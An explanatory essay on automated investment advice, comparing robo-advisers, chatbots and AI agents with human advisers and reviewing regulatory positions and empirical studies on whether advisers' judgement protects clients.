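# Human judgement in automated investment advice: what is lost when no adviser checks the decision, and what could replace the check

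## How automated investment advice is produced

In automated investment advice, software uses facts about a client to recommend where to invest, with little or no involvement by a human adviser in the individual case. The most established form is the robo-adviser. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises investment advisers in the United States, uses the term for registered advisers that give advice online by computer algorithm, often with limited human interaction (SEC, 2017). The first robo-advisers opened around 2010. People have since begun to ask general-purpose chatbots about money too. These are language-model assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that are not authorised as financial advisers. Some firms are also trying out AI agents, which can place trades as well as recommend them.

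In traditional investment advice, a human adviser normally reviews a recommendation before it takes effect and can object to it. Critics of automation often call this review a "gut check" because it draws on the adviser's experience and on things about the client that aren't on any form. Automated services differ in how much of this review they remove.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

Maria, an invented client, is 34 and has a steady salary and $40,000 in savings. She uses her phone to open an account with a robo-adviser similar to Wealthfront, a Californian firm that has run an automated programme since December 2011 and publishes its client contract.

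The client first fills in a questionnaire. *Robo-Advising* (Bianchi and Brière, 2021) lists the usual items: age, marital status, net worth, how long the money can stay invested, and attitude to risk. Often the client also picks a goal, such as retirement or a house, from a menu. US and EU rules both require firms to ask questions of this kind to establish suitability, meaning that a recommendation fits the client's finances, aims and ability to bear loss. A traditional adviser would have the first conversation with the client at this stage, and on hearing "a house" may ask when she plans to buy, with whom, and what happens if she loses her job. The questionnaire covers what its designers chose to include, and savings the client keeps elsewhere rarely enter the calculation. Under the Wealthfront (2025) contract, the client promises that the information is complete and accurate, and must update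 it when circumstances change.

The software then turns her answers into a risk score. A good score reflects both risk tolerance, which is how much risk a client says she is willing to take, and risk capacity, which is how much loss she can afford, given her income, savings, debts and the date she needs the money. Suppose Maria answers that she would stay calm through a 30% fall, but she wants the $40,000 for a house deposit in two years. Her tolerance is high, but her capacity is low because a 30% fall just before the purchase would leave her with $28,000 and probably no house. If the same money were for her retirement, she would have three decades to recover.

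An adviser who hears that a client needs the money in two years might question a risky portfolio. Software can do the same if someone has written a rule that caps risk when the date is near. Bianchi and Brière found that most robo-advisers rely on the client's own assessment of her risk tolerance and that only some measure her capacity to take risk. According to Wealthfront's *General Disclosures*, its questionnaire evaluates both ability and willingness to take risk.

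Next comes the portfolio. The commonest method goes back to the economist Harry Markowitz, who in 1952 treated the choice of investments as a trade between expected return and risk. In its textbook form, the software looks for the mix of assets that gives the highest value of

expected return − (λ ÷ 2) × variance

where variance measures how widely the portfolio's returns swing and λ stands for how strongly the client dislikes such swings. A high λ pushes the answer towards bonds and cash, a low one towards shares. Beketov, Lehmann and Wittke, whose survey of 219 robo-advisers in 28 countries Bianchi and Brière cite, found this method or a variant of it at 40% of them. Others use ready-made sample portfolios. Either way Maria contributes very little to the calculation: her answers set λ, or place her in a band, and the firm supplies the rest. A traditional adviser would have presented the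 result to her and watched her reaction.

Wealthfront's software then buys the investments, mostly exchange-traded funds, which are baskets of shares or bonds that trade like a single share. The client can adjust the recommended mix but cannot order a particular trade at a particular time, and the contract lets the firm buy and sell "without consultation with the Client". Many human managers also have this kind of authority, but they can still call the client before they trade.

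After that the software keeps the portfolio close to its target mix. Say Maria holds 60% in shares ($24,000) and 40% in bonds ($16,000). If her shares rise by a quarter and her bonds don't change in value, she has $30,000 in shares out of $46,000, or about 65%. To get back to 60%, the software sells $2,400 of shares and buys bonds with the proceeds. This is called rebalancing, and no person decides on it. Wealthfront's software also sells funds that have fallen and buys close substitutes, to realise losses that reduce the client's tax.

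A traditional adviser would have spoken to Maria again at a yearly review, and perhaps after a bad month in the markets. Wealthfront emails her every quarter to ask whether anything has changed, and its support staff answer questions about the account. It delivers recommendations only through its site and app, and the contract rules out any obligation to give them by telephone or in a meeting. If Maria loses her job in March and ignores the April email, trading continues as before. Much of the reason is price, since the annual fee of 0.25% comes to $100 on $40,000, which does not buy much of an adviser's time.

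### Where the judgement went

People still design the process. They chose the questions, decided how many points each answer earns, picked the asset classes and the fund to represent each, and set the amount of drift that triggers a sale. They can also change all of it. Wealthfront, for example, may revise a client's plan from time to time within the limits of her profile. But no one considers Maria in particular any longer. Lambrecht, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2026), in *On the Benefits of Robo-Advice in Financial Markets*, point out that robo-advisers give the same strategy to everyone in the same category.

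Designers can build some of a good adviser's prudence into a robo-adviser's rules. In Europe, where firms must ask about a client's knowledge and experience, robo-advisers lower the risk score of people who know little about finance, which is roughly what a careful adviser would do. But Bianchi and Brière report that robo-advisers recommend considerably different portfolios for the same investor profile, so a client's savings depend on which robo-adviser they use. A mistake in a rule also affects every client the rule covers, whereas a human adviser's blind spot affects only that adviser's clients.

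In staff guidance of February 2017, the SEC placed robo-advisers under the same fiduciary duty as all other registered advisers, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty in the client's interest. This duty includes disclosure. Willkie's *SEC Division of Investment Management Issues Guidance Update for Robo-Advisers* (2017), a law firm's summary, lists what the staff suggested that firms tell clients: that an algorithm manages the account, what it assumes, what its limits are, and when clients should update their answers. A client who reads these disclosures knows that nobody is reviewing her case, but disclosure does not provide that review.

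### Who sees the advice, and who can stop it

Some robo-advisers only recommend investments and leave the client to buy them, while others trade unless the client objects. Lambrecht and colleagues compared these approaches in a ten-week experiment, for which they initially recruited 1,000 people in the UK. Those who joined the investment stage each managed an endowment of £50. One group invested alone, a second received advice from an algorithm, and a third had an algorithm that carried out its own recommendations unless the participant overruled it. By the last round, about 38% of those investing alone had moved entirely into cash, compared with 25% of those who received advice and 0.4% of those whose algorithm traded by default. The researchers valued the benefit of default trading over investing alone at almost £7.50 per person.

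Much of this large benefit came from removing a step at which people tended to do nothing. But the algorithm in the experiment was guaranteed to be right, because it solved for the best portfolio using each participant's measured risk preferences. The inertia that kept people in a good portfolio would presumably also keep them in a bad one, but the experiment did not include that case.

A general-purpose chatbot has no required questionnaire; the user types what seems relevant and gets an answer in prose. Nobody at the company that built the chatbot reads the answer first, and nothing happens until the user acts, so only the user checks it. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the UK, commissioned a survey of 5,026 adults in April 2026. In the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, 62% to 80% of people who had used AI while shopping for a financial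 product, depending on the product, compared the AI's advice with other information. Only 13% to 21% spoke to a person at a financial firm or other organisation.

AI agents can act on advice as well as produce it. The FCA survey described two versions. In one, the agent proposes a step, such as moving spare money into savings or changing investments within set limits, and the client approves or rejects it each time. In the other, the client gives instructions in advance and the agent then acts on its own. Mills (2026), in *The Mills Review*, a study for the FCA, calls the client an "approver" in the first version and an "observer" in the second. Maria is already an observer, because her robo-adviser trades without asking her. However, her robo-adviser can do only a few things by fixed rules, whereas an agent in Mills's sense works out for itself how to go about a task, which tools to use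 and when to ask.

Some arrangements fall in between. Wealthfront offers a savings feature that moves excess cash out of a client's current account. It emails the client first and makes the transfer unless she cancels within 24 hours.

Hybrid services add a human adviser to the automated process in one of two ways. In some, software runs the portfolio and an adviser is available to clients who ask. In others, an adviser reviews the recommendation before it goes ahead. Only the second kind restores the adviser's intuitive check on the decision, because a client who has not noticed a problem has no reason to call.

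| Service | Who sees the advice before it takes effect | Who can stop it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robo-adviser that trades for the client | The client sees the initial plan; nobody need see the later trades | The client, by changing her profile or leaving; the firm, by changing its rules |
| Robo-adviser that only recommends | The client | The client, by not buying |
| General-purpose chatbot | The client, and anyone she decides to ask | The client, by not acting |
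| AI agent that asks each time | The client | The client, by refusing |
| AI agent with standing instructions | Possibly nobody | The client, through the limits she set beforehand |
| Hybrid, adviser on request | The client, and the adviser if she asks | The client, perhaps on the adviser's warning |
| Hybrid, adviser reviews first | The adviser and usually the client | The adviser or the client |

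### How many people use these services

Estimates of the robo-advice market are rough. Lambrecht and colleagues, citing the data company Statista, put assets under management at close to two trillion in 2025. Bianchi and Brière gave a figure of about $1 trillion for 2021, also from Statista, and projections for 2022 ranging from $1.7 trillion to $4.6 trillion. The market has grown, but by much less than the higher projections suggested. Individual clients' holdings are sizeable. Wealthfront's *Form 10-K* (2026), its annual report to investors, gives average platform assets of about $66,000 per client at the end of January 2026, including cash accounts as well as automated portfolios.

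Figures on chatbot use come from surveys, and they differ partly because the survey questions differ. In the FCA survey, 16% of consumers were currently using an AI tool for at least one personal finance task, which could be as simple as budgeting. Of these, 61% asked it to suggest what they should do. Lloyds Banking Group found that 56% of adults had used AI for financial advice in the preceding twelve months, according to ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation*. The longer period is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The FCA figure is safer to rely on because its questions and sample are public.

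AI use is much higher among people facing an investment decision. In the FCA survey, around a third of those who had shopped for investments or pensions in the past year used AI to do it. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, said in October 2026 that four in five less experienced investors under 40 had used AI to help with investing, according to the trade magazine COVER. That figure covers a narrow group, and "help" may only mean that AI explained a term.

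In the FCA survey, 26% of all respondents thought tools like ChatGPT were a reliable source of financial information or advice, as did 57% of those who already used AI for their finances. When the survey described an AI service for saving and investing, 34% said they would probably or definitely use one that only made suggestions. The share fell to 28% if the service could act with permission each time, and to 20% if it acted alone on instructions. *Three-quarters of UK adults would let AI handle financial tasks* (Ingham, 2026) similarly reports that, in a poll by the research firm Attest, most people would hand over some task but few would let an assistant move their savings or trade their investments.

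*Five million Brits harmed by wrong AI advice* (2026), a survey by the price-comparison service Uswitch, found that 18% of UK adults had acted on a chatbot's personal advice without a second opinion, though this covered health and relationships as well as money. Someone in the UK who follows a general-purpose chatbot's investment advice has no formal route to redress, but only 40% of the FCA's respondents knew this. Among those who used AI for their finances, 41% believed that they could make a formal complaint or go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between consumers and firms, about twice the share in the whole sample.

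It is harder to tell whether chatbots are displacing human advisers. *Younger adults will consult AI before a financial advisor on money problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports an Attest survey of 2,000 UK adults in which 11% of under-45s seek financial advice from chatbots and 9% from human advisers. That gap is too small to support the headline. In the Uswitch survey, 38% would definitely or maybe use a chatbot instead of a financial adviser for a money decision, but most of them probably had no adviser to replace, since Mills puts the share of UK consumers who use traditional advice at 9%.

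## The argument that a human adviser is a safeguard

Critics of automated advice hold that clients lose protection when no adviser looks at a recommendation before it takes effect. They seldom write the argument out in full, but it goes roughly like this:

1. No set of rules can foresee every case in which a recommendation would harm a client.
2. A human adviser notices some of the cases the rules miss, and can do something about them.
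3. Software does only what its designers specified, so it will go ahead with a harmful recommendation that the rules allow.
4. Nothing else in the service does the adviser's work.
5. Removing the adviser therefore removes protection.

The argument's first step is hard to dispute. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, gave an example in its *Report on Digital Investment Advice* (March 2016), reprinted in Morgan Lewis' *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (2017), a law firm's compilation of official texts. To lower a married client's tax bill, software may sell a fund at a loss in one of her accounts without any information about the other accounts she and her husband hold. The couple can end up with losses they cannot use. A firm can add a question about spouses once someone has spotted this problem, but it won't have anticipated every other one.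 How many such problems remain, and how much they cost clients, are empirical questions.

A human adviser may or may not notice a fact that should affect the advice. Maria might mention to an adviser that half of her house deposit belongs to her brother. But the adviser might equally never ask, or might hear it and recommend the same portfolio anyway.

The third step is true of robo-advisers almost by design. *Financial Robots as Instruments of Fiduciary Loyalty* (Degeling and Hudson, 2018) describes robo-advice as a decision tree in which the firm has laid out every path and every possible recommendation in advance. The step fits chatbots less well. A language model may warn against putting a house deposit in shares even though nobody wrote a rule about deposits, but the user can't tell beforehand whether it will.

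Whether other checks replace the adviser's depends on the service. Clients check some recommendations themselves, and firms test their software and monitor its trades. To replace the adviser, these checks would have to catch the cases an adviser would catch. For example, testing the code before launch can't reveal that a client will lose her job in March.

Even if all four premises hold, they do not show that clients are worse off without advisers. An adviser who prevents some bad decisions may cause others, for instance by recommending an expensive fund. Critics also need to show that advisers prevent more harm than they cause, and by enough to justify the fee. Automated advice also takes no safeguard away from clients who never had an adviser.

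### What a gut check does

An adviser's "gut check" combines three safeguards, and a client can lose any one of them without losing the others. Suppose Maria types "20 years" instead of "2 years" and the software puts her house deposit almost entirely into shares. An adviser who had talked to her would probably notice the mistake. He could also hold the order until he had spoken to her. If he let it through, he would be accountable to Maria and to his firm.

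An employee on a robo-adviser's support desk might notice the problem when Maria writes in about the flat she is buying, but have no authority to hold a trade. Maria can stop the trades by changing her profile, but she won't if she doesn't know anything is wrong. The firm may be accountable for the advice even though none of its staff saw it.

These gaps need different remedies. Better questions help a firm notice that a recommendation is wrong for a client. A waiting period or a fixed limit on risk can stop a harmful decision even if no one understands the client. Legal liability mostly takes effect after the harm is done, although the prospect of paying for it gives a firm a reason to check recommendations more carefully beforehand. Bringing back an adviser achieves all of this only if the adviser has the relevant facts, the power to say no and some responsibility for the result.

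### The Massachusetts policy statement

The Massachusetts Securities Division made the strongest official version of the argument. In a policy statement of April 1, 2016, it said that fully automated robo-advisers, as firms typically structure them, "may be inherently unable to act as fiduciaries". William Galvin, who headed the Division, said that firms which build portfolios by computer, fail to get to know their customers and decline most of the fiduciary duty "are not performing the duties of investment advisers" (Insurance Journal, 2016).

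Most of the Division's reasons concern what the firm fails to find out. The Division observed in its policy statement that robo-advisers typically don't ask about assets a client holds elsewhere, and instead have her agree that those are her own responsibility. When its enforcement staff asked firms whether they considered a client's total finances when advising, some replied that they did not, because they did not provide financial planning. The Division also objected that firms rely on clients to report changes in their lives and often decline to carry out periodic reviews. Firms accept the answers to the questionnaire without checking them, and they may not know whether the person typing is a child or someone whose mental capacity has declined. They also don't usually establish whether an automated portfolio is right for the client, who has to work that out herself and "self-select" out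 if it isn't.

The rest of the case was about firms that call themselves fiduciaries in public and then disclaim the duty in their contracts. One client agreement made the client responsible for determining that the investments were in her best interests. Many also required clients to indemnify the firm for losses in the account. The Division accepted that a contract can narrow what an adviser does, but it would not let a state-registered firm contract out of the core of the relationship.

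There is some tension between "inherently" and "typically structured". A firm can fix most of these faults without hiring an adviser. It can ask about outside assets, send regular reminders (as Wealthfront does every quarter) and delete the indemnity clause. The fault that looks hardest to fix is failing to recognise a confused or impaired client who has filled in the form plausibly. A conversation gives an adviser a chance to notice this, which a short form does not. But the Division offered no evidence of how often advisers notice it. It also conceded in a footnote that traditional advisers sometimes make clients responsible for reporting changes too, which is not in itself a breach of duty.

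The statement also applied only to firms registering with the state. Since 2002 the SEC has let firms that advise exclusively through interactive websites register federally even if they manage too little money to qualify otherwise, so many of the firms that worried the Division could avoid registering with the state. For the others, the Division promised to decide case by case until regulators had settled on a framework for automated advice. The Massachusetts Securities Division has not withdrawn its position, and its *Policy Statements* page, whose newest entry dates from October 2025, still lists the statement.

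In July 2016 the Division issued a companion statement for human advisers who outsource portfolio work to a robo-adviser. If clients could buy the same service directly, the adviser must tell them so. The Division evidently did not think the presence of a person was enough, since the adviser must also explain what he or she adds for the extra fee, such as setting goals with the client or continuing to review the portfolio.

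### What FINRA wrote about human judgement

Critics have also cited FINRA's report of March 2016 in support of this argument. Melanie Fein, a lawyer and former senior counsel to the Federal Reserve's board of governors, had argued since 2015 that robo-advisers fall short as fiduciaries. In *FINRA's Report on Robo-Advisors*, Fein (2016) wrote that the regulator's report "supports the view" that a trained professional's judgement is a necessary part of the fiduciary standard. *No, Robos Still Can't Act as Fiduciaries, Attorney Contends*, an account of her paper in the trade publication Financial Planning, quotes her as saying that the "implication" of FINRA's report is that robo-advisers cannot give fiduciary advice. Later that year, coverage of the debate by NAPA, a trade association for advisers to workplace retirement plans, presented her inference as something FINRA itself "had said".

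FINRA's report does not make human judgement a condition of fiduciary advice, or of sound advice. Early in the report, FINRA asks whether software can incorporate the skill, knowledge and service of well-trained and ethical professionals, and whether such software can give sound personal advice, but it moves on without "venturing to answer these questions". It states that the report creates no new legal requirements, and that the rules discussed there apply to broker-dealers, whereas robo-advisers are typically registered as investment advisers. FINRA considered that the same core principles for getting to know a client apply whether the advice comes from a professional or an algorithm.

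Fein's inference has some basis, because FINRA did describe advantages to involving a person. The robo-advisers it reviewed asked clients between four and twelve questions, while a professional can keep asking until they have a nuanced picture of the client's needs. FINRA thought a conversation with a professional could resolve many of its concerns about suitability. It also recommended that firms find out whether a client's needs go beyond what a digital service can handle, in which case they could refer the client to a professional.

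Fein emphasised portfolio analysis, which includes working out how a client's holdings would fare in events such as a global recession. She argued that a robo-adviser which cannot analyse the overall portfolio "cannot perform a critical function". FINRA had listed portfolio analysis as typical only of tools built for professionals, but it was describing products on the market in 2015. Consumer tools generally lacked the feature then, which doesn't mean that software can't analyse a portfolio.

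Other passages weaken her argument. FINRA thought a discussion could resolve contradictions in a client's answers, but so could a purely digital service that pointed them out and asked further questions. It mainly criticized firms that averaged the conflicting answers, since this can put a client in a portfolio riskier than the client can tolerate. It also noted that the quality of a professional's questions depends on the professional's skill, and that removing the individual adviser also removes that adviser's conflicts of interest with the client.

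The regulators had come closer to Fein's position a year earlier. In May 2015 FINRA and the SEC jointly warned investors that, without a person to talk to, they might lose the value that "human judgment and oversight" may add. Their example of a bad result was much like Maria's case. A tool estimates from the client's age how long her money can stay invested, but she needs some of it in a few years for a house. The warning advised investors what to look out for and did not define what a fiduciary must do.

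The Massachusetts statement relies on Fein's first paper, *Robo-Advisors* (Fein, 2015), for the claim that automated firms may fail the standard of care. The fund manager Federated Investors commissioned that paper, according to Financial Planning's *Regulators May Put Robo Firms Under Fiduciary Microscope*.

Fein later narrowed her claim. As NAPA reported, she granted that robo-advisers are fiduciaries in that they are registered advisers who owe their clients loyalty. She objected that their advice, which addresses one goal at a time, falls short of the "prudent investor" standard of care. That standard comes from trust law and requires a trustee to invest with care, skill and caution, considering the portfolio as a whole. The disagreement is therefore about how much care the law requires and who must meet that standard.

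### Human advice can be narrow too

The fullest reply appeared in *The Evolution of Advice*, an October 2016 Morgan Lewis white paper by two of the firm's lawyers, Jennifer Klass and Eric Perelman. They disclosed that the firm represents companies offering digital advice. Scott MacKillop wrote in an InvestmentNews opinion piece, *Fiduciary double standard gives robos a free ride*, that one of these companies was the robo-adviser Betterment.

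Klass and Perelman argued that what an adviser owes depends on the service agreed with the client, not on a single standard of care for all advice, though the agreement can't abolish the duty altogether. The prudent investor rule is also a default that the terms of a trust can change. Traditional advisers often limit their services. Some write a one-time financial plan and take no responsibility for updating it. Others manage one part of a client's money and disclaim responsibility for the rest. By this argument, if a human adviser may manage Maria's house fund without looking at her pension, so may a robo-adviser.

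This works rather well as a reply to the Massachusetts statement, because the Division had compared actual robo-advisers with an idealised human adviser who considers everything. It also matters outside the law, because many people who pay a human adviser have never had all their finances examined, so automation can't have taken that away from them.

MacKillop thought the argument let robo-advisers disclaim everything that made the fiduciary relationship worth having. He asked what would happen to a human adviser who assigned portfolios based on 10 or 12 written answers and never spoke to the client. He treated it as obvious that the SEC would object, but cited no case in which it had. He too had a stake, as the head of a firm that sells investment management to human advisers.

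He was right that an agreed scope settles only what the firm owes, not what protection the client has. An adviser whom Maria hires solely to manage her house fund may still hear, in passing, that she is about to lose her job. The adviser has no duty to ask about it, but he can react. Much of what people mean by a gut check is this kind of reaction, which would never appear in a contract. Neither side offered evidence on whether advisers with a narrow brief really behave this way.

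Klass and Perelman's second reply was that digital advice is human advice, since investment professionals develop and oversee the algorithms. The software therefore doesn't act alone, and it applies their judgement without getting tired or distracted. But if Maria's answers are misleading, it will apply that judgement just as consistently to a false description of her.

Third, they cited a finding by the research firm Cerulli that only 8% of advisers accept clients with less than $100,000. With $40,000, Maria would have trouble finding one. For people like her, they wrote, the choice is between digital advice and no advice. This is the most damaging reply to the argument as a whole, because automation doesn't take an adviser away from a client who never had one. But Maria may still be less safe with the robo-adviser than without it, since she might otherwise have left her deposit in a savings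 account, where it could not have fallen by 30%. Automated advice should be compared with whatever the client would otherwise have done, which for some clients is less risky than a portfolio that doesn't fit them.

### What the law asks of advisers

Ji (2017) gave a more detached defence of robo-advisers in *Are Robots Good Fiduciaries?*, a note in the *Columbia Law Review*. Ji described a popular narrative, spread by investment professionals and the press, that robo-advisers are structurally incapable of taking enough care, and argued that it misstates the law on traditional advice.

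The Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the main federal statute on investment advice, originally covered little beyond registration, disclosure and fraud. The Supreme Court read a fiduciary duty into it in 1963. Since then the SEC has filled in much of the detail through enforcement actions, which it generally brings only against egregious violations. Minor cases tend to settle before a court analyses them. As a result, Ji wrote, the law is scattered and its standards are unclear. It is hard to argue that software must fail a standard of care that nobody has spelled out for human advisers. When the SEC's staff issued guidance in 2017, they evidently saw no structural bar to software meeting the standard either. Ji wanted regulators to focus less on the quality of robo-advisers' recommendations and more on conflicts of interest, which a firm can build into its algorithm.

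This is persuasive as a legal argument, but it offers clients little reassurance. If the law never required much of human advisers, then the attentive ones were doing more than they had to, and a robo-adviser can satisfy the same rules without replacing that extra attention. Ji also cited research in which fewer than 2% of middle-class American households used a financial planner, compared with 60% of affluent ones, which supports Klass and Perelman's point about access.

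The complaint that nobody is responsible for automated advice has a clearer answer in Australian law. Degeling and Hudson argue that advice can have an adviser even when no person was directly involved in giving it. The legal entity that chose the questions, paths and possible outcomes gave the advice, much as it would have through an employee, and the robot only delivered it. A robo-adviser's client therefore has someone to hold responsible, at least in principle. Someone who follows a general-purpose chatbot's advice is in a much weaker position. In the UK, for example, they have no formal route to redress.

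Degeling and Hudson also argue that a robo-adviser can meet all its duties under Australia's Corporations Act and still risk breaching its duties in equity, the body of judge-made law in which fiduciary duties originated. The Act regulates "financial product advice", meaning recommendations or opinions intended to influence a decision about a financial product. But a robo-adviser may influence a client before it mentions any product. Suppose a client ticks "security in retirement" and the firm's decision tree sends her to retirement savings and life insurance. The firm has in effect told her which financial problem to work on. Degeling and Hudson call this "advice about advice". The Act may not cover it, but a court applying equity would consider the whole course of dealing between firm and client.

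Equity also sets a higher bar for consent. A fiduciary with a conflict of interest needs the client's agreement after full disclosure, but on a typical platform the client clicks "I agree" before answering any questions. Degeling and Hudson doubt that firms can easily get proper consent this way. Their argument undermines the assumption that a firm faces no further legal risk once it complies with the statute. It gives less support for restoring the gut check, because it mainly concerns firms whose interests conflict with the client's. A robo-adviser with no such conflict could still invest Maria's deposit in shares because nobody noticed the date.

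### Advice as an act of judgement

Advisers now make the same argument against language models. In *AI isn't ready to advise*, an October 2025 opinion piece for the trade site Mortgage Solutions, Murphy objected to the FCA's suggestions that AI might one day take on more of the advice process. Murphy wrote that checking identity documents or assessing what a client can afford is work for tools, but that advice is "an act of judgement" that depends on experience and on each client's circumstances.

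Murphy's evidence was a test by Investing Insiders in which AI tools answered 100 questions about savings, housing and retirement. The test found 56% of the answers correct, 27% misleading and 17% wrong. Murphy gave no score for human advisers on the same questions, and results from 2025 are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The argument did not rest on accuracy, however, because Murphy accepted that AI will improve, perhaps dramatically, and argued that it will still not understand people.

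The examples are more useful than that general claim. A couple may choose a longer mortgage to continue paying for childcare. An older borrower may accept a higher interest rate to keep some flexibility. A reviewer who saw only the figures might think both decisions were mistakes. But in each case, the client knows the missing fact and could tell anyone who asked. Software can be tested on whether it asks and uses the answer sensibly. Murphy doesn't cite such a test and seems to regard the matter as settled.

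Murphy was writing about mortgages, where the client usually makes one large decision and an adviser has an obvious moment to question it. A robo-adviser, by contrast, may trade for decades. Murphy also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, since mortgage advisers would lose business if the regulator let software do more of their work.

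## How well human advisers catch bad advice

The case for keeping a human adviser depends on advisers usually noticing when an investment is wrong for a client and acting on it. Economists have tested this mainly by studying advised clients' portfolios rather than the moments when an adviser stepped in, so much of the evidence is indirect. It is discouraging about the investments advisers choose and more favourable about their ability to reassure clients.

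### Clients with planted mistakes

Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) ran the most direct test, in *The Market for Financial Advice*. They trained people to pose as clients, meet financial advisers and present portfolios that the researchers had designed. Some portfolios had a fault that suited the adviser's financial interests. For example, a client who chases returns keeps moving money into whatever has recently risen, which gives the adviser more to sell. Other portfolios ran against the adviser's interests, holding either stock in the client's own employer or very cheap index funds, which track a market.

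The advisers studied by Mullainathan and colleagues tended to encourage clients to chase returns. They also tended to push actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a cheap, well-diversified portfolio of index funds. An adviser with sound judgement would have questioned the return-chasing and left the index funds alone. Mullainathan and colleagues concluded that advisers fail to correct their clients' biases and often reinforce the ones that serve the advisers' interests.

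When an adviser talks a client out of a cheap index fund, the adviser's review causes the mistake. A client who bought the same fund through a robo-adviser would have kept it. But the mystery shoppers were strangers to the advisers, so the study can't show what an adviser notices about a client he has known for ten years. It also predates some reforms to advisers' pay, such as the UK's ban on commissions in 2013.

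### Portfolios that resemble the adviser

Records from real accounts cover longer relationships. *Retail Financial Advice* (Foerster, Linnainmaa and colleagues, 2017) used data from four large Canadian financial institutions on more than 10,000 advisers and their 800,000 clients. The data included most of what an adviser would need to tailor a portfolio, such as the client's age, income, occupation, risk tolerance, financial knowledge and investment horizon. The researchers measured how well these facts explained the proportion of each portfolio held in shares.

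Advisers did adjust portfolios to their clients. On average, the least risk-tolerant clients held 40% in shares and the most risk-tolerant held 80%. Clients also held less in shares as they approached retirement, though only by 5 to 10 percentage points. Occupation had a weaker effect, sometimes in the wrong direction. Self-employed people and finance workers held slightly more in shares than others, although their pay is probably less steady and more likely to fall when markets do, which is normally a reason to hold less.

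All the recorded client characteristics together explained only 12% of the variation in how much clients held in shares. Adding the adviser's identity raised this to 30%. Two clients with the same recorded characteristics can therefore get quite different portfolios because they have different advisers. In a ranking of advisers from least to most invested in shares, a client of the adviser three-quarters of the way up would hold 20 percentage points more in shares than a client of the adviser a quarter of the way up. On Maria's $40,000 that is an extra $8,000 in shares, and a 30% fall in share prices would cost her an extra $2,400.

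An adviser's clients might resemble each other because cautious clients choose cautious advisers, not because the adviser influences them. To test this, Foerster and colleagues followed clients who had to change adviser because the old one had died, retired or resigned. The clients' portfolios moved away from the old adviser's usual mix and towards the new adviser's. The adviser's own portfolio also strongly predicted what the clients held.

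Client characteristics may explain so little because good advisers act on facts that no form records, such as the brother who owns half of Maria's deposit. Such facts differ from one client to the next, so they can't explain why one adviser's clients have similar portfolios. They could explain some of the 70% of the variation that neither the recorded characteristics nor the adviser's identity accounts for. Chance, or investments the client bought years earlier, could also explain some of it, so the study is consistent with advisers using personal judgement but doesn't show that they did.

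This advice was also expensive. Advised portfolios cost 2.5% a year in total, 1.5 percentage points more than life-cycle funds, which hold mostly shares when the investor is young and move into safer assets on a fixed schedule as retirement approaches. On $40,000, the difference is $600 a year. A client paying that much could reasonably expect more tailoring than an age-based schedule provides.

### Advisers who make the same mistakes themselves

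Commissions are the usual explanation for expensive advice. If they fully explained it, advisers would sell costly funds to clients and buy better ones for themselves. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) tested this explanation by looking at how advisers invested their own money. The study used trading records for more than 4,000 advisers and almost 500,000 clients at two Canadian firms between 1999 and 2013.

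With their own money, most advisers traded frequently, diversified too little, bought funds that had recently done well and preferred expensive, actively managed ones, much as their clients did. The advisers' funds charged 2.44% a year on average, compared with 2.35% for clients' funds. After fees, both groups earned about 3% a year less than they would have from passive investments of similar risk. At that rate, Maria would be about $1,200 behind after one year.

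Linnainmaa and colleagues found that the advisers continued to hold expensive portfolios after leaving the industry, when they had no clients left to persuade. This suggests that they hadn't bought these funds only to convince clients that the funds were good. In the 2018 working paper of the same title, Linnainmaa and colleagues add that the average adviser would have earned more by copying the clients' portfolios.

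An adviser's sincere belief in bad advice is a bigger problem for the gut check than dishonesty would be. An adviser who believes that an expensive fund will beat the market can review it carefully and still find nothing wrong with it. Banning commissions won't change his mind either. His beliefs also affect how much his clients earn. In the working paper, the researchers ranked advisers by how well their own investments had done before fees, and clients of the bottom tenth earned 1.6 percentage points less than clients of the top tenth.

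The results may not apply everywhere. The Canadian advisers owed their clients no fiduciary duty, only a weaker obligation to deal fairly and recommend suitable investments, and the two firms handled about 5% of the business in their part of the industry. The researchers also do not claim that conflicts of interest are unimportant. Some advisers in the sample may well have put commissions first, and a firm can profit from sincere advisers whose beliefs cost clients money.

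The same research team compared clients who changed advisers and found that lasting differences between clients affected their portfolios, in addition to the effect of their recorded traits. This gives some support to the idea that personal facts missing from the form influence advice, but it could equally mean that advisers give in to stubborn clients.

Employers don't reliably remove the worst advisers. In a 2018 working paper, the economists Egan, Matvos and Seru found that advisers who commit misconduct often stay at their firm or move to another in the industry. Clients therefore can't take an adviser's continued employment as proof of good judgement or honesty.

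### The same cases for every adviser

Account records show what a client ended up with, but they don't separate the adviser's opinion from the client's wishes. An experiment can separate them by giving every adviser the same clients. For *Financial advice behavior* (2025), Baeckström and Matkovskyy surveyed 190 advisers at private banks in Western Europe in late 2019 and early 2020. Each adviser read descriptions of ten invented clients, with details such as age, wealth, income and investment experience, and for each client recommended one of seven portfolios, ranging from the safest to the riskiest.

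For these invented clients, recommendations depended mostly on the client's age and how much risk the adviser thought the client would accept. The adviser's own portfolio made little difference, except that advisers who took more risk with their own money were more likely to recommend the riskiest portfolios.

The same advisers also reported what their real clients held, and these portfolios resembled the advisers' own more clearly. Advisers who held 31 percentage points more in shares than their colleagues had clients who held about 5 points more. The link was weaker among older and more experienced advisers. These figures are the advisers' own estimates, and clients willing to take more risk may have sought out advisers who were too. Even so, the contrast with the invented cases suggests that advisers can judge a client on the facts when the facts are written out for them. In ordinary practice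 they gather the facts themselves over several meetings, and nobody checks their judgement against a colleague's.

Baeckström and Matkovskyy gave the same cases to two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2 Flash-Lite, which have since been replaced by newer models. When the models had no information about the human adviser, they chose safer portfolios than the professionals did. On the seven-step scale, the difference was about a fifth of a step for GPT-4o and more than a full step for Gemini. The researchers consider this caution a drawback because safer portfolios have lower expected returns. But the cases had no correct answers, so neither the models nor the professionals could be scored. A safer portfolio may be right for Maria's house deposit but wrong for a rich client with decades to invest.

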